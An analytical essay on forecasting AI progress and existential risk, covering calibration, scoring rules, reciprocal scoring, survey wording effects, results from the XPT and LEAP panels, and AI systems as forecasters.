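Three forecasts of 20%, 30% and 50% are calibrated as a group if exactly one of the three events occurs. Höltgen argues that the events in such a group should matter equally to the person using the forecasts, though their stated probabilities can differ. Suppose each event that occurs causes the same loss *c*. The expected total loss is then *c* × Σ*p<sub>i</sub>*, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the forecast probability of event *i*, and the actual total loss is *c* × Σ*y<sub>i</sub>*, where *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Calibration makes these totals equal. If the stakes vary, the same reasoning applies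 to each level of stakes separately, and adding up the levels gives his general result that total expected utility equals total utility received. So if the predictions for two policies are both calibrated in this way, the policy with the higher expected utility will turn out better.

Suppose a company gives the model in A another 1,000 tasks and gets the same pattern of failures. Checking an answer costs 1 unit and catches any mistake, while an unchecked mistake costs 5 units, so checking is worthwhile if the probability of failure is above 20%.

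- With a 10% probability of failure for every task, the company checks nothing. It expects 100 failures at a cost of 500, and pays 500.
- With 40% for browser tasks and 6.7% for the others, it checks the 100 browser tasks at a cost of 100. It expects 60 failures among the rest at a cost of 300. It pays 400 in total, as expected.

The company's budget is correct under both policies if the forecasts are calibrated. Resolution makes the budget smaller under the second policy. If the forecasts are only approximately calibrated, the total is still approximately right.

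Example D falls outside this result because nothing else the forecaster predicts has the same stakes. A set with only one forecast is calibrated only if that forecast is at or very near 0% or 100%, whichever matches the outcome. Adding extinction from pandemics, asteroids and nuclear war gives a set of four, but the probabilities would typically add up to a small fraction, while the number of extinctions will be 0 or 1. Höltgen still thinks that a method's good calibration in the past gives some reason, possibly a very small one, to trust its next prediction. He suggests that people should be more averse to risk when making a few grave decisions than when making many small ones.

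### Whether a lone forecast can be wrong

The Cosmos Institute's essay against assigning numbers to D argues that no outcome could show an estimate of 30% to be wrong, because the estimate allows a 70% chance that humanity survives and a 30% chance that it does not. The essay concludes that such figures are unfalsifiable and therefore tell people nothing about the world.

Taken literally, this would also rule out a single forecast of a 30% chance of rain, since neither rain nor sunshine refutes it. But an outcome can be evidence for one forecast over another without refuting either. Survival to 2100 would be ten times as probable if the chance of extinction were 50% than if it were 95%. That is fairly strong evidence for the lower forecast, although the essay claims that no observation could settle a dispute between the two. The gap between two people's logarithmic scores on a question is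 the logarithm of this likelihood ratio. Between forecasts of 10% and 1% the ratio would be only 1.1, and between the 25% and 0.1% that the two sides gave in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, it would be 1.3. Survival would therefore be strong evidence against the highest published estimates and almost none against the others, and it would come too late to guide policy.

Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends assigning probabilities to one-off events by pointing to what good forecasters achieve. When Samotsvety, a highly successful forecasting team, gives Joe Biden a 17% chance of impeachment, that number has properties that 38% does not. Events the team gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. Other good forecasters would arrive at a similar figure, and the team changes its estimate by a sensible amount when relevant news arrives. An oil trader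 who used the team's numbers would do better over the years than one who used random numbers. Alexander thinks it would be perverse to deny that 17% is "the chance" of impeachment merely because the event is a one-off.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that only repeatable events can have useful probabilities. It gives much less support to Alexander's own 20% estimate that AI will destroy humanity. Nobody has a set of comparable forecasts on which to check calibration. Good forecasters do not arrive at similar figures, and in the adversarial collaboration they sometimes disagreed about whether a piece of news should raise or lower their estimates. Humanity has only one decision to make, so it cannot benefit over many decisions as the oil trader does. Alexander replies that a number is still the clearest way to express even a lightly held opinion, which is a good reason to state one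 but does not give anyone else a reason to adopt it.

The Cosmos Institute has a better argument than the one about falsifiability. It points out that superforecasters earned their calibration on questions with short deadlines, similar past events and chances to correct mistakes, and concludes that their calibration tells us nothing about their figure for D. That conclusion is too strong, since habits such as checking base rates and noticing inconsistent answers should help with most questions, though how much they help with D is unknown.

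### Detecting overestimated tail risks

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster's habit of overestimating tail risks, the risks of very improbable events, is "simply empirically undetectable", even from a long record. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% for anything less likely than that. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for F to have the same chance of a better Brier score.

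Most of the difficulty comes from giving the two forecasters different questions. F may get a set in which unlikely things happen more often than they should, and this luck swamps G's tiny error. Tournaments usually avoid the problem by asking everyone the same questions. Writing *ε* for G's minimum of 0.01, the calculation for the logarithmic score then goes as follows:

1. F and G give identical forecasts, and so get identical scores, whenever the true probability *p* is at least *ε*. Only the other 1% of questions can separate them.
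2. If one of those improbable events does not occur, F gains about *ε* − *p* on G. If it does occur, G gains ln(*ε*/*p*) on F.
3. Averaged over values of *p* from 0 to *ε*, F's expected lead is *ε*/4 per improbable question. Over all questions it is *ε*²/4, or 0.000025.
4. The variance of the difference between their scores is also about *ε*²/4 per question.
5. F has a 95% chance of being ahead after *N* questions if the expected lead is 1.645 times its standard deviation. That requires *N* × *ε*²/4 = 1.645 × √(*N* × *ε*²/4), so *N* = 1.645² × 4/*ε*², or about 108,000.

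For the Brier score, the expected lead is *ε*³/3 and the variance is *ε*⁴/3, which gives *N* = 1.645² × 3/*ε*², or about 81,000 questions. Since only one question in a hundred affects the comparison, an organiser who asked only questions with true probabilities under 1% would need a hundredth as many.

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's figure | 100 million | 1 trillion |
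| Different questions, full calculation | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same questions, all under 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The second row is a check on a footnote in which Narayanan and Kapoor derive their figures. They correctly find that F's expected lead is proportional to *ε*² for the logarithmic score and *ε*³ for the Brier score. But they leave out the constants and take the variance of each forecaster's score to be about 0.1 under both rules, when it is 0.25 for the logarithmic score and 0.039 for the Brier score. Including the constants and the correct variances strengthens their case, by a factor of about 20 for the logarithmic score. The figures in the last row are slightly too low because they assume the scores follow a bell curve, which fits poorly when so few improbable events occur in a thousand questions. A better approximation gives about 1,400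 questions for the logarithmic score and 1,000 for the Brier score.

Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million. By the rule of three, if that forecaster gives 1% to 300 independent events and none occurs, that is enough to cast serious doubt on the forecasts. If the forecaster instead says one in 10,000 when the true probability is one in a million, the same test needs about 30,000 events.

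The original claim is partly right. On a mixed set of questions, F's average lead of 0.000025 is too small to notice next to an average penalty of 0.5, so a forecaster's rank in an ordinary tournament doesn't show how well they forecast tail risks. Testing that requires many questions specifically about rare events, with deadlines close enough to check the answers. The events also have to be reasonably independent, because a thousand questions about one possible war provide far less evidence than a thousand questions about unrelated events. Even then, a forecaster might be accurate about floods and coups but exaggerate the risk of extinction, and no number of questions about other events would reveal that error.

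A mathematical result supports the same conclusion for forecasts of sizes, such as how many people an AI accident might kill. A "tail index" describes how quickly the probability falls as the size grows. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) reports a proof that no proper scoring rule can reliably tell tail indices apart, because two forecasts with different indices can have arbitrarily close scores. The forecasts may give the same probabilities for every size likely to occur and differ only for much larger ones. The theorem doesn't rule out testing a forecast for a fixed threshold, such as more than 100 deaths, if enough comparable cases accumulate.

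### Whether the logarithmic score rewards high estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest a reason forecasters might inflate their estimates of D. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to an event that occurs, but only a small one for overestimating the probability of a rare event. They argue that a forecaster who has only a range in mind should therefore report its higher end.

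Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of some event is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. These possibilities affect the expected logarithmic score only through their average, 2.8%. The table shows how three reports would score.

| Report | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.3%, in the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale | 0.163 |
| 2.8%, the mean | 0.127 |
| 10%, the top | 0.166 |

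Reporting the top of the range scores slightly worse than reporting the middle. The best report is the mean, as they concede in a footnote to their essay. The mean is higher than three of the four possibilities and about nine times the middle value, because a single high possibility contributes most of the average. Their observation that published numbers may be well above what forecasters consider typical therefore has some merit. But the infinite penalty is not the cause, because the mean is also the best report under the Brier score, which has no such penalty.

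The mean is the credence that Lewis's Principal Principle requires of someone unsure of the chance, so it does not exaggerate the risk, and 2.8% is the fair price for a bet in this case. Narayanan and Kapoor think the median may be closer to what people call a "true belief". A forecaster could publish both, but someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the mean.

Paying forecasters for accuracy gives them a reason to understate the probability of extinction. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. A bankrupt firm will not pay, so the employee cares only about the score if the firm survives, and should report 0%. A forecaster whose prize for D arrives in 2101 has the same incentive. A proper score no longer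 guarantees that honest reporting maximizes the expected reward, because whether the forecaster is paid depends on the outcome. Scoring only a random tenth of the questions would not cause this problem, since it reduces every expected reward in the same proportion.

### Predicting other forecasters

When forecasts must be scored before the outcome is known, an organiser can compare them with other people's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting forecasters with strong records, dividing them into independent groups and rewarding each person for predicting another group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects that group to work hard and judge well can best predict its median by making her own best estimate of the truth.

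That reasoning depends on what the forecasters expect of one another. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say 0 without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody would gain by being the only one to change their answer. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if everyone knows that at least one of them will do the work, and if everyone who does the work expects the others to reach the same figure.

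In an experiment reported in a preprint, 1,284 online participants answered ten questions about events less than a month away, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another competed for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had its prizes awarded at random. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the superforecaster group and −0.34 for the control group. The difference between the first two could easily have arisen by chance. On another measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the accuracy group did somewhat better than the superforecaster group, scoring −0.61 compared with −0.51.

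Lehmann points out that these participants were predicting the answer of an expert panel, not of a group like themselves, so they had unusually good reason to treat that answer as a stand-in for the truth. In a second study, two teams of skilled forecasters predicted each other's forecasts of how government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under policies that governments did not adopt, so the study demonstrates the method but does not directly check its accuracy. According to Lehmann, Atanasov and colleagues have since found that scoring people against a combined forecast improved their judgements of low-probability events about as much as Brier scoring did.

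Private information is a difficulty for all such methods. In a game that rewards two players for giving a picture the same label, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write just "lynx", because the other player is more likely to write that. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or 0.5%. This works for an article in a foreign language, but it would not help an employee of an AI company who has seen confidential test results, because the other team could not find them.

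The assumption that careful work leads everyone to the same figure is hardest to accept for D. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, and the two groups that Karger and colleagues studied still did not converge. If effort does not lead to a common answer, forecasters are rewarded for predicting what other people think. A sceptic who believes 0.1% but has to predict the concerned group's median should answer 25%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tournament's published medians now give future participants an easy number to copy. Estimates could then move closer together without anyone learning anything about AI.

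More elaborate methods ask each person for an answer and a prediction of everyone else's answers. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding honesty when nobody can check the truth. He does not yet recommend them for science, policy or business, because the evidence is weak and most are too complicated for participants to understand. In one experiment with a related scheme, people who played repeatedly soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more. Participants paid a fixed fee were more truthful, though honesty took no effort in this game and cheating was easy.

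In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using reciprocal scoring both for long-range probabilities and for forecasters' predictions of which short-run questions their peers will find most informative, which explanations most insightful and which safety measures most effective. They argue that this would be worth doing even if it improved knowledge only modestly and only about the next one to five years. Ordinary scoring can also eventually check forecasts over that period.

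## How forecasts about AI have fared

Some forecasts about AI can already be checked against outcomes. The XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, had 169 participants and 172 questions, 38 of which had answers by mid-2025. Those 38 covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

AI advanced faster than either group of participants expected. The table gives the probabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute reports for four outcomes that occurred. The first three are scores on tests for language models. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

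| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the last outcome, example C, 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so an outsider who had trusted the two groups equally should have favoured the experts by 3.7 to 1 after that one result.

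The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

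Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be luck. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, failed to beat two formulas that require no knowledge of the subject, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned improbable events that did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmarks fit neither description well, so this result is no reason to expect the no-change formula to work for them.

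Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that the medians beat the no-change formula, but they did not beat the trend. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports an early survey of AI researchers, had warned that political experts did worse than crude extrapolation in a long-term study. It also noted, as a reason for hope, that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy had been very regular over long periods, even though nobody could predict the individual breakthroughs.

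The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about extinction (example D) and other long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, which rules out a strong link but not a weak one. A study of 169 people would usually miss a true correlation of 0.1, and a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, which makes any link harder to detect. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

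### How much four outcomes can show

An average of 9.7% for things that happened looks like bad calibration, though even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is sometimes surprised. If each percentage in the table is the probability of a result at least as good, or at least as early, as the actual one, a calibrated forecaster's percentages should be spread evenly between 0 and 100% over many questions, averaging about 50%.

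The four outcomes were far from independent. All four depended on how quickly language models would improve, and a person who misjudged that in 2022 would have gone wrong on all of them. In the extreme case, where the four count as a single outcome, a calibrated forecaster would assign it a percentage as low as the superforecasters' average of 9.7% about one time in ten, and one as low as the experts' 24.6% about one time in four. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of four percentages with an average that low would be about 1 in 1,000 for the superforecasters' figure and about 1 in 25 for the experts'.

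The superforecasters probably did expect too little of AI in 2022, while the experts' record is compatible with moderate bad luck. More questions about language models over the same three years would have added little evidence, because the results would mostly have reflected the same surprise, so evidence from other periods is more useful.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023 and found that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. Scores on tests such as MATH fell in the far upper tail of their forecasts. His experiment shares a benchmark and part of its period with the XPT, so it is only partly independent evidence. The review recommends tournaments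 on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, because no one can directly check a forecaster's calibration on AGI.

### A monthly panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began such a project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. It surveys the same people every month and is due to run until 2028. The panel started with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. Panelists give a central forecast and a range, and explain their reasoning.

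Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, used the ranges to compare each expert's uncertainty with the disagreement between experts, and found that each accounts for roughly half of the total variation in the forecasts. A government that relied on a single expert's range would therefore see only about half of the variation. For example, when asked what share of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered by AI, the top quarter of experts gave central forecasts of 50% or more, and the bottom quarter gave 10% or less. Profession explained little of the disagreement. Of 408 comparisons between groups of experts, 32 (7.8%) showed statistically significant differences, and about 5% would do so by chance alone.

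Early results suggest that the panel underestimates short-term progress. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

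A commenter pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four previous leaders had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. If the 15 problems are a random sample of hard problems, five successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 62%. The highest of many noisy scores also tends to exaggerate what the best system can do. The forecast was still wrong, because it was about the published score, but ability may have improved less than the score suggests.

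The second result concerns METR's time horizon, measured at 80% success instead of 50%. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the longest horizon by the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This exceeded the public's median 18 days after the survey opened, and a further 10% increase by December would exceed the experts' median too.

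The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implied a doubling about every seven months. Yet the median expert did not expect the horizon to reach 8 hours until 2030, which would mean it doubled only about once every three years after reaching 3.4 hours. The two medians may come from different people, but they suggest that the panel expected a sharp slowdown after 2026. Superforecasters expected 8 hours by 2028 and the public by 2037.

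These early results probably make the panel look more pessimistic than it will turn out to be. Both questions are about the highest value reached by a deadline, so a forecast that is too low is proved wrong as soon as a model beats it, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. Example C has a similar bias. If no AI system had reached gold level in 2025, participants who expected that result in 2025 would have been wrong, but the question of when it would happen would still be open. Most of LEAP's questions concern the end of 2026, 2030 or 2040, and the panel's calibration can be judged only when all the questions have resolved.

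### Expecting too much

By contrast, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her work on AI timelines, reports on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. She recorded her predictions for the end of 2025 on December 13, 2024, in a survey run by the forecasting group Sage. A week later, the best FrontierMath score rose from about 2% to 24%.

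Her revenue forecast was far too low. She expected the annualised revenue of the leading AI companies (December's revenue multiplied by 12) to grow from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but Sage's figure for December 2025 was $30.5 billion. Part of the error may come from her starting figure. A friend of hers put the starting revenue at $6.4 billion, and the growth she predicted would then have led to about $24 billion, which is still too low but much closer.

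Cotra notes that people usually expect the reverse, with forecasters underestimating benchmark results and overestimating practical use. Her record covers one person, one year and a handful of tests, so it does not cancel out the XPT's, but it does show why correcting every AI forecast upwards would be a mistake. The XPT forecasts were made before ChatGPT was released, whereas forecasters in late 2024 had already seen two years of rapid progress. Forecasters who adjust after underestimating progress can easily overestimate it on the next question.

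Some company leaders expected far more. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. At that point, the best model METR had measured still failed about half of the programming tasks that take a person five hours. Musk gave no numerical probability for 2025, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for his claim.

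Cotra's predictions for 2026 are easier to check. She lists five tasks that AI systems will probably be able to do by the end of the year and five that they probably will not, and she is about 80% confident in each prediction, so she should get about eight of the ten right. If the predictions are independent and the 80% is accurate, there is about a 3% chance that she gets fewer than six right. Her central forecast for METR's 50% time horizon is 24 hours, but it may be impossible to score because METR's current tasks can reliably measure only up to 16 hours.

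### Asking for a date or a probability

A record like Cotra's depends on questions with clear answers. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive can shift by decades with small changes in the question.

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its central question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some participants estimate the number of years until the chance of such machines reaches a fixed probability, such as 50%. Others estimate the probability for fixed years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept the questions almost the same as in earlier editions.

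Both forms of the question concern the same curve, so they should produce the same answers, but in 2016 they did not. Researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%. The question with fixed years therefore implied a later date for a 50% chance. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate 2019 survey, also found that wording affected forecasts of high-level machine intelligence.

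One possible explanation is that asking when the chance will reach 50% encourages people to imagine the event happening, while asking about a fixed date makes it easier to imagine that it has not happened. A participant could check for this effect by answering both forms of the question. Someone who says the chance will reach 50% in 40 years, but also puts the chance within 40 years at 30%, has contradicted themselves and has to decide which answer to change. AI Impacts instead gives each form to different people and combines the results, so its published dates partly depend on how many people received each form.

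The difference between forecasts for tasks and occupations is much larger. AI Impacts asks some researchers when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when every *occupation* will be fully automatable. The table shows the dates at which the combined forecasts reach a 50% probability.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
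| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks, but in the latest survey it is 56 years later. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the difference is so large, though the definitions and the form of the questions may contribute. The occupations question also follows questions about particular jobs, including one that the participant expects to be among the last to disappear. This may remind participants of obstacles that the word "task" does not bring to mind.

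AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in 2026, using answers from December 2024. It invited 19,874 people, and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less at the conferences the survey samples from.

The date for tasks moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one. Wording cannot explain the shift, since the questions hardly changed, and eight years without such machines should, if anything, have pushed the date later. But different people answered each survey. LEAP provides a cleaner comparison because the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 twice between mid-2025 and spring 2026. They used a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity.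 The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants changed their rating by no more than one point.

AI Impacts also asks for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, which is a broader outcome than D. The wording seems to matter less here, since the general version of the question produced a mean of 18.3% in the latest edition and all three versions together produced 18.2%. The median for the general version rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%, but this may exaggerate the change in opinion. Many people answer 5% or 10% because they favour round numbers, and 51% of those who answered any version gave at least 10%, so a small number of people moving from 5% to 10% can double the median.

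### A share of votes reported as a probability

The first LEAP report had a subtler wording problem. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Panelists then estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid progress" in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The report instead stated that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

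Three different numbers are easy to confuse here:

1. the probability that progress will be rapid;
2. the probability that more panelists will choose "rapid" than either alternative;
3. the percentage of panelists who will choose "rapid".

The panel had answered the third question, but a footnote described the second, and the main text presented the panel's responses as if they were answers to the first.

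The difference can be large. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They expect 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it does not. The institute scored the answers by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share, which is

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%.

Someone with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would give rapid progress a probability of less than 5%. If they expected only 5% of the panel to choose "rapid" by mistake, the same answer would imply a probability of 22.5%. We can't tell from the published average which of these beliefs the respondents held.

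Two readers raised the problem in November 2025, and the institute corrected the report. It now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended asking about the panel's votes because anyone can count them, while people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. It also thought the problem had little effect on the report's main findings, since each rested on several pieces of evidence.

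Both sides have a point. A question that nobody can score does not help with calibration, but correcting the description afterwards does not show which question the panelists thought they were answering. The scenarios took up three and a half pages, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted he had answered as if the question were about the probability of rapid progress. The better of the two readers' suggestions was to ask for that probability directly and then ask separately how the panel would vote.

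A third objection was that the "slow" scenario already included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. A panelist who expected less than that still had to treat "slow" as the closest match, so even a correct probability for it would not mean that they expected everything in the description. The institute accepted that reports of the results should mention that each scenario was only the *best match* of the three.

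A later question avoided the first mistake because it was explicitly about the probability of a judgement by the panel. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, defined as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If the panel does agree, the median expert sees an even chance that it will do so by 2050. Multiplying the two medians gives about a 40% chance by that year. Reporting 2050 as the experts' date for AGI would leave out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree before 2100.

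### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now answer forecasting questions themselves. Karger, Bastani and colleagues created ForecastBench to compare the systems' accuracy with people's. As Epoch AI explains, the questions are about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so a model cannot have learned the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms. A computer generates the rest from data such as share prices and economic statistics.

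In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's leading system searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which often require judgement about unusual events.

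"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a result at least as unfavourable to it about 41% of the time. The figure for the Google DeepMind system was 14%, which is stronger evidence of a difference but still not enough to establish one. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

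In another contest, however, ten professional forecasters beat the forecasting platform Metaculus's ten best bots on 99 questions in spring 2026, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. Some papers have claimed, based on tests using past events, that AI systems beat superforecasters. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, argues against trusting those claims because information about the outcome can leak into the test.

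The ForecastBench results also cover short periods. A system can enter the main ranking 50 days after it submits its forecasts, and a preliminary ranking after about 10. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest deadlines, and that more of them come from data series than from markets. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the point about deadlines is easy to check. ForecastBench started in 2024, so none of its questions has yet run for three years, the time between the 2022 forecasts in example C and the Olympiad result.

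## How to tell a defensible estimate from a biased one

Forecasters have no track record on questions like human extinction from AI (example D), but anyone can check how they arrived at their estimates. Critics often call an estimate biased when the problem is ignorance or disagreement, though bias, ignorance and disagreement each leave different evidence.

Bias is a tendency to err in one direction. It can show up in a long series of resolved questions, if someone's misses fall mostly on one side, or in answers that change for reasons unrelated to the question. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes two surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. In the first, 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction. A follow-up survey of the same group first listed some unlikely events, such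 as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked people to complete "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The evidence about AI had not changed, so at least one version of the question must have severely biased the answers, though the surveys can't show which.

Ignorance shows in how wide a range of answers one careful person could defend, and that range can stay wide even with plenty of data. Researchers catalogued over 13,000 terrorist attacks and found a regular relationship between an attack's size and its frequency. When titotal extended the relationship to the whole human population, it gave terrorism a 3-in-a-billion probability of causing extinction within 50 years. This estimate isn't slanted, but it is very uncertain, because the data cover about three orders of magnitude and the relationship would have to hold for another seven.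 If the line relating size to frequency bends down slightly, the probability could be 1,000 times lower.

In a disagreement, people's estimates stay fairly steady and far apart even after they share their evidence. The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk ended with the two groups' medians at 0.12% and 20%. If the evidence supports any single figure, at least one group is far from it, but the gap doesn't show which. Agreement would not prove much either, since a whole group can share a bias.

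### Eight tests

An estimate is easier to defend if the forecaster can answer yes to these questions:

1. Does the estimate concern a defined event, with a date and any conditions? Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% probability to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the figure, but only because the question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Someone who read only the title would take it for a forecast of AGI.
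2. Is there a stated starting point, and has the forecaster tried others? Laplace's rule gave D anything from 0.02% to 51%, depending on the first year of the record. A forecaster who reports only one starting point may have chosen it for its answer.
3. Do the answers to related questions fit together? One published defence of AI forecasting imagines a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if that happened. These figures are incoherent. The attack alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total.
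4. How far does the answer move when each input changes? Readers can then see which assumption they have to accept, and researchers can see what to study.
5. Has the forecaster named evidence that would move the number, and in which direction? Otherwise almost any news can later pass for support.
6. Does the estimate allow for the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong?
7. Does the forecaster have a record on comparable questions? They should be similar in subject, time span and rarity, because a good general record can coexist with large undetected errors about very rare events.
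8. Can the forecaster avoid gaining from the answer, in money, status or acceptance by a group? Someone with an interest may still be right, but readers then have more reason to check everything else themselves.

A forecaster can pass most of these tests with a bad estimate by writing a thorough report. Only the seventh test compares forecasts with what happened. The others make mistakes harder to hide from other people.

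### Multiplying steps

Forecasters often divide a question into steps that must all happen, then multiply the probabilities. For three steps, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

The multiplication rule is correct, but a small error repeated at every step can greatly change the result. Ten steps at 60% each give a final probability of 0.6%, while ten at 80% give 10.7%, almost 18 times as much. Few people can tell whether a development two decades away is 60% or 80% likely.

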